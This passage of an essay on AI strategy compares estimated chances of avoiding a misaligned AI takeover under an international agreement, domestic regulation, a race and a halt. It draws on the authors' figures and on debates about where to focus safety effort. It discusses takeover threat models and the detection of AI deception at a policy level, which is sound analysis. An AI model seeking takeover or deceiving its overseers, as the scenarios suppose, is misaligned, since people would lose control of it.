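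Plan S, the halt, has no row of its own, and the five authors count its chance of happening under "Other". This is a serious gap, because the team says that Plan S might be better than Plan A, and the 2024 chart shows a moratorium as the better choice if alignment is very hard. The team says the choice depends on how long an agreement between the United States and China would last and how hard alignment is. It also grants that a halt is simpler, so well-meaning officials who are not experts would be less likely to get it wrong.

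According to Rodriguez and Cox, Kokotajlo put the chance of Plan A or something like it at 5–20% in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, higher than the 3–15% in the supplement. The ranges mostly overlap, and the interview estimate covers more outcomes. For instance, a slowdown that kept some research secret might count towards the interview estimate but not the supplement's. Neither estimate supports treating an agreement as likely, or as too unlikely to be worth pursuing.

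### Seeking an agreement or preparing to do without one

Lifland's figures can be used to compare the two kinds of work. By these estimates, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 25% under Plan D and 72% under Plan A. If a campaign for an agreement moves one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.47 percentage points.

Suppose that alignment researchers and security engineers make a race less dangerous, raising Plan D's chance of success from 25% to 30%. If a race has a 30% chance of happening, the overall chance of avoiding a takeover rises by 0.3 × 5, or 1.5 percentage points. The campaign would have to shift about 3.2 percentage points of probability from Plan D to Plan A to do as much good.

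In general, if a race has probability *p* and preparation raises its chance of success by *g* points, the campaign has to move

*pg*/(*a* − *d*)

points to match it, where *a* and *d* are the chances of success under Plans A and D. Preparation is worth more when a race is likely, and an agreement is worth more when it is much safer than a race.

The choice therefore depends on which number is easier to change. If Plan A's chance is 9%, the middle of the estimated range, a shift of 3.2 percentage points would increase it by more than a third.

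Lifland's figures also allow a rough estimate of how much safety work it would take to improve a race by 5 points. If the whole difference between Plans A and D came from the amount of safety work, and each tenfold increase helped equally, going from 200 researcher-years to a million would add about 13 points per tenfold increase. A 5-point gain would then need about 2.5 times as much work, or 500 researcher-years. The real requirement is probably higher, because Plan A also provides more time and compute. The amount of campaigning needed to raise the chance of a treaty by a third is harder to calculate.

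People can also work towards domestic regulation. Moving a point of probability from Plan D to Plan C+ adds 0.20 points, less than half as much as moving it to Plan A. Working for regulation is still the better choice if the same effort can move more than 2.35 times as much probability. That seems possible, because a domestic law doesn't need a foreign government's consent, and the authors mostly give Plan C+ better odds than Plan A. Regulation might also lead to an international agreement, as the AI Futures Project now hopes, which would make it more valuable than the table shows.

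Preparing for a race can make sense even for people who hope for a better outcome, because likely futures matter even when they are bad. If Plan A has a 9% chance of happening and Plan D a 30% chance, Plan A contributes about 6.5 percentage points to the overall chance of avoiding a misaligned takeover and Plan D contributes 7.5. On these estimates, a world that avoids such a takeover is slightly more likely to have done so by getting through a race than by carrying out Plan A.

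### How much the estimates can bear

Lifland says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures, but is confident that Plan A is substantially better than Plans B, C and D. The people who made the estimates spent much of a year working on the same scenario, so their agreement on this is weaker evidence than agreement among five strangers would be.

The strategists disagree widely about how dangerous a race is. Kokotajlo gives a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover under Plan D, while Greenblatt gives 55%. The individual estimates for Plan A are much closer, ranging from 70% to 81%. The break-even point therefore depends heavily on whose estimates one uses.

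| Whose estimates | Chance of a race | Chance that a race avoids takeover | Shift to Plan A worth as much as a 5-point improvement in a race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 30% | 10% | 2.1–2.5 points |
| Lifland | 25% | 25% | 2.7 points |
| Greenblatt | 28% | 55% | 5.4–9.3 points |

A campaigner would have to shift at least twice as much probability under Greenblatt's estimates as under Kokotajlo's to match the same technical improvement. Two people who prefer the same plan can therefore have good reason to spend their time differently.

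The strategists disagree slightly more about Plan C. Larsen and Kokotajlo put the chance of a misaligned takeover at roughly 70%, Lifland and Dean at about half, Brendan Halstead at about a third and Greenblatt at about 20%. Lifland's own table, however, implies 60%. He may have had slightly different versions of the plan in mind, but the 10-point difference between his two estimates is twice the gap between Plans C and C+ in the table, so the small gaps between neighbouring plans mean very little.

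Greenblatt's figures show a similar gap. In 2025 he gave a 7% risk of takeover under his Plan A, but the range for *AI 2040*'s Plan A implies that every author, including him, now puts the risk at 19% or more. He may have become more worried, or the two plans may be defined differently. His 2025 plan assumes strong cooperation, while the *AI 2040* figure is for an attempt at Plan A, which could be clumsy or collapse.

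The odds of avoiding a takeover under Plan A depend heavily on whether the agreement collapses. Rodriguez and Cox report a risk of catastrophe of roughly 15% even under Plan A. Suppose this is the risk if governments keep the agreement, and that if it collapses, the chance of avoiding a takeover is 25%, Lifland's estimate for a race. The agreement would then have to hold about 78% of the time to match his overall figure of 72%.

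If the agreement collapsed, the result could also be worse than an ordinary race, because chips and banned techniques would have piled up in the meantime. Forethought adds that the number of projects that could set off an intelligence explosion would grow throughout the 2030s. If a collapse left only a 10% chance of avoiding a takeover, the agreement would have to hold about 83% of the time to justify the same 72%. That is a lot to expect of a deal that has to survive two presidential elections and frequent disputes about which systems are safe.

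The starting date may also be too late. Lifland assumes that each plan begins in early 2029, but Kokotajlo told a Senate subcommittee in September 2026 that there was about an even chance that AI would automate the whole research process by the end of 2028. If that happened, negotiations would begin during an intelligence explosion, and Plan A would have much less than a 72% chance of preventing a takeover. Plan A's advantage therefore depends partly on starting sooner, which would also make the plan less likely to happen.

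The plans have not had equal attention either. The day after the scenario came out, Larsen (2026) wrote in *Plan A* that the team still had "tons of uncertainty" about the best strategy. He also observed that nobody had publicly worked through a rival proposal in nearly as much depth, which makes the rivals more likely to have hidden difficulties, so they could be even worse than they look. But the team spent a year improving Plan A, and a similar effort might have found better versions of the others. Larsen wants people to write competing scenarios, and estimates made after that work would deserve more trust.

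Finally, the figures will not persuade anyone who rejects the assumptions behind them. Someone who thinks a race has a 95% chance of avoiding a takeover could gain at most 5 percentage points from any agreement, and might reasonably decide that this did not justify the surveillance and the concentration of government power. Someone who thinks a race is almost certain to end in disaster would also distrust the 40–50% that Lifland gives the fallback plans. Both would have to argue about how hard alignment is before they could use the table.

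### Whether one kind of work spoils the other

The worked example treats campaigning and preparation as separate, but each can change the other's odds of success. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, argues that some people now damage the fallback plans for very little gain. Until about 2023, he says, most people in AI safety thought a global pause was unlikely and prepared for a race. He thinks they were right to put more effort into a pause after ChatGPT made the public aware of AI's implications, but that some have now gone too far.

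SURA, Alexander's abbreviation for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness", is the view that a company worried about alignment has a duty to stop developing AI even if its rivals carry on, and that its worried employees should resign. Alexander would rather keep careful companies in the lead. If a global pause failed, they could agree to stop for as long as their joint lead lasted. They would save this pause for the last moment, because AI systems just short of superintelligence would be the most useful for alignment research. He admits that this is dangerous, but finds it hard to think of a better plan if a global pause can't be achieved in time.

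Lifland's numbers can be used to estimate how much good stopping alone would have to do to offset its harm. Suppose Plan C has a 15% chance of happening, and that without the careful companies all of those futures would become ordinary races. The chance of avoiding a takeover in them would fall from 40% to 25%, lowering the overall chance by about 2.3 points. To make up for this, the companies' departure would have to move nearly 5 points of probability from Plan D to Plan A. If Plan A's chance started at 9%, it would have to rise to almost 14%.

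A dramatic resignation by a leading company might do that. The company would be giving up a lot, so its resignation would be more convincing than another open letter. But Alexander's objection is strong if the main effect would be a few days of headlines, after which less careful companies hired the staff and took the customers. The calculation also depends on the careful companies using their lead to work on safety. If they would have raced anyway, little would be lost when they left. At least one reply on LessWrong accused Alexander of attacking a straw man.

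Preparing for a race can also make an agreement less likely. A careful company has to build very capable AI to stay in front, which pushes its rivals to go faster and leaves less time to negotiate. In the worked example, preparation added 1.5 points to the overall chance of avoiding a takeover. If the same work also shifted more than about 3.6 points of probability from Plan A to a race, it would do more harm than good, even though the race would now have a 30% chance of avoiding a takeover. This risk is greater for work that helps one company lead than for work that any company could use, such as better ways to detect deception. Research on detecting deception could even make an agreement more likely by giving governments clearer evidence that AI is dangerous.

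*How should we split focus between aligning AI vs. slowing it down?* (Herd and cousin_it, 2026) discusses how to divide money and effort between the two approaches. The two writers exchanged statements privately and revised them in reply to each other until neither wanted to make further changes. They convinced each other on many points, and their positions moved much closer together. They point out that both kinds of work already receive substantial money. A donor therefore only has to decide which would gain more from the next grant, not which is better overall. The answer can change as one becomes well funded or an opportunity opens in the other.
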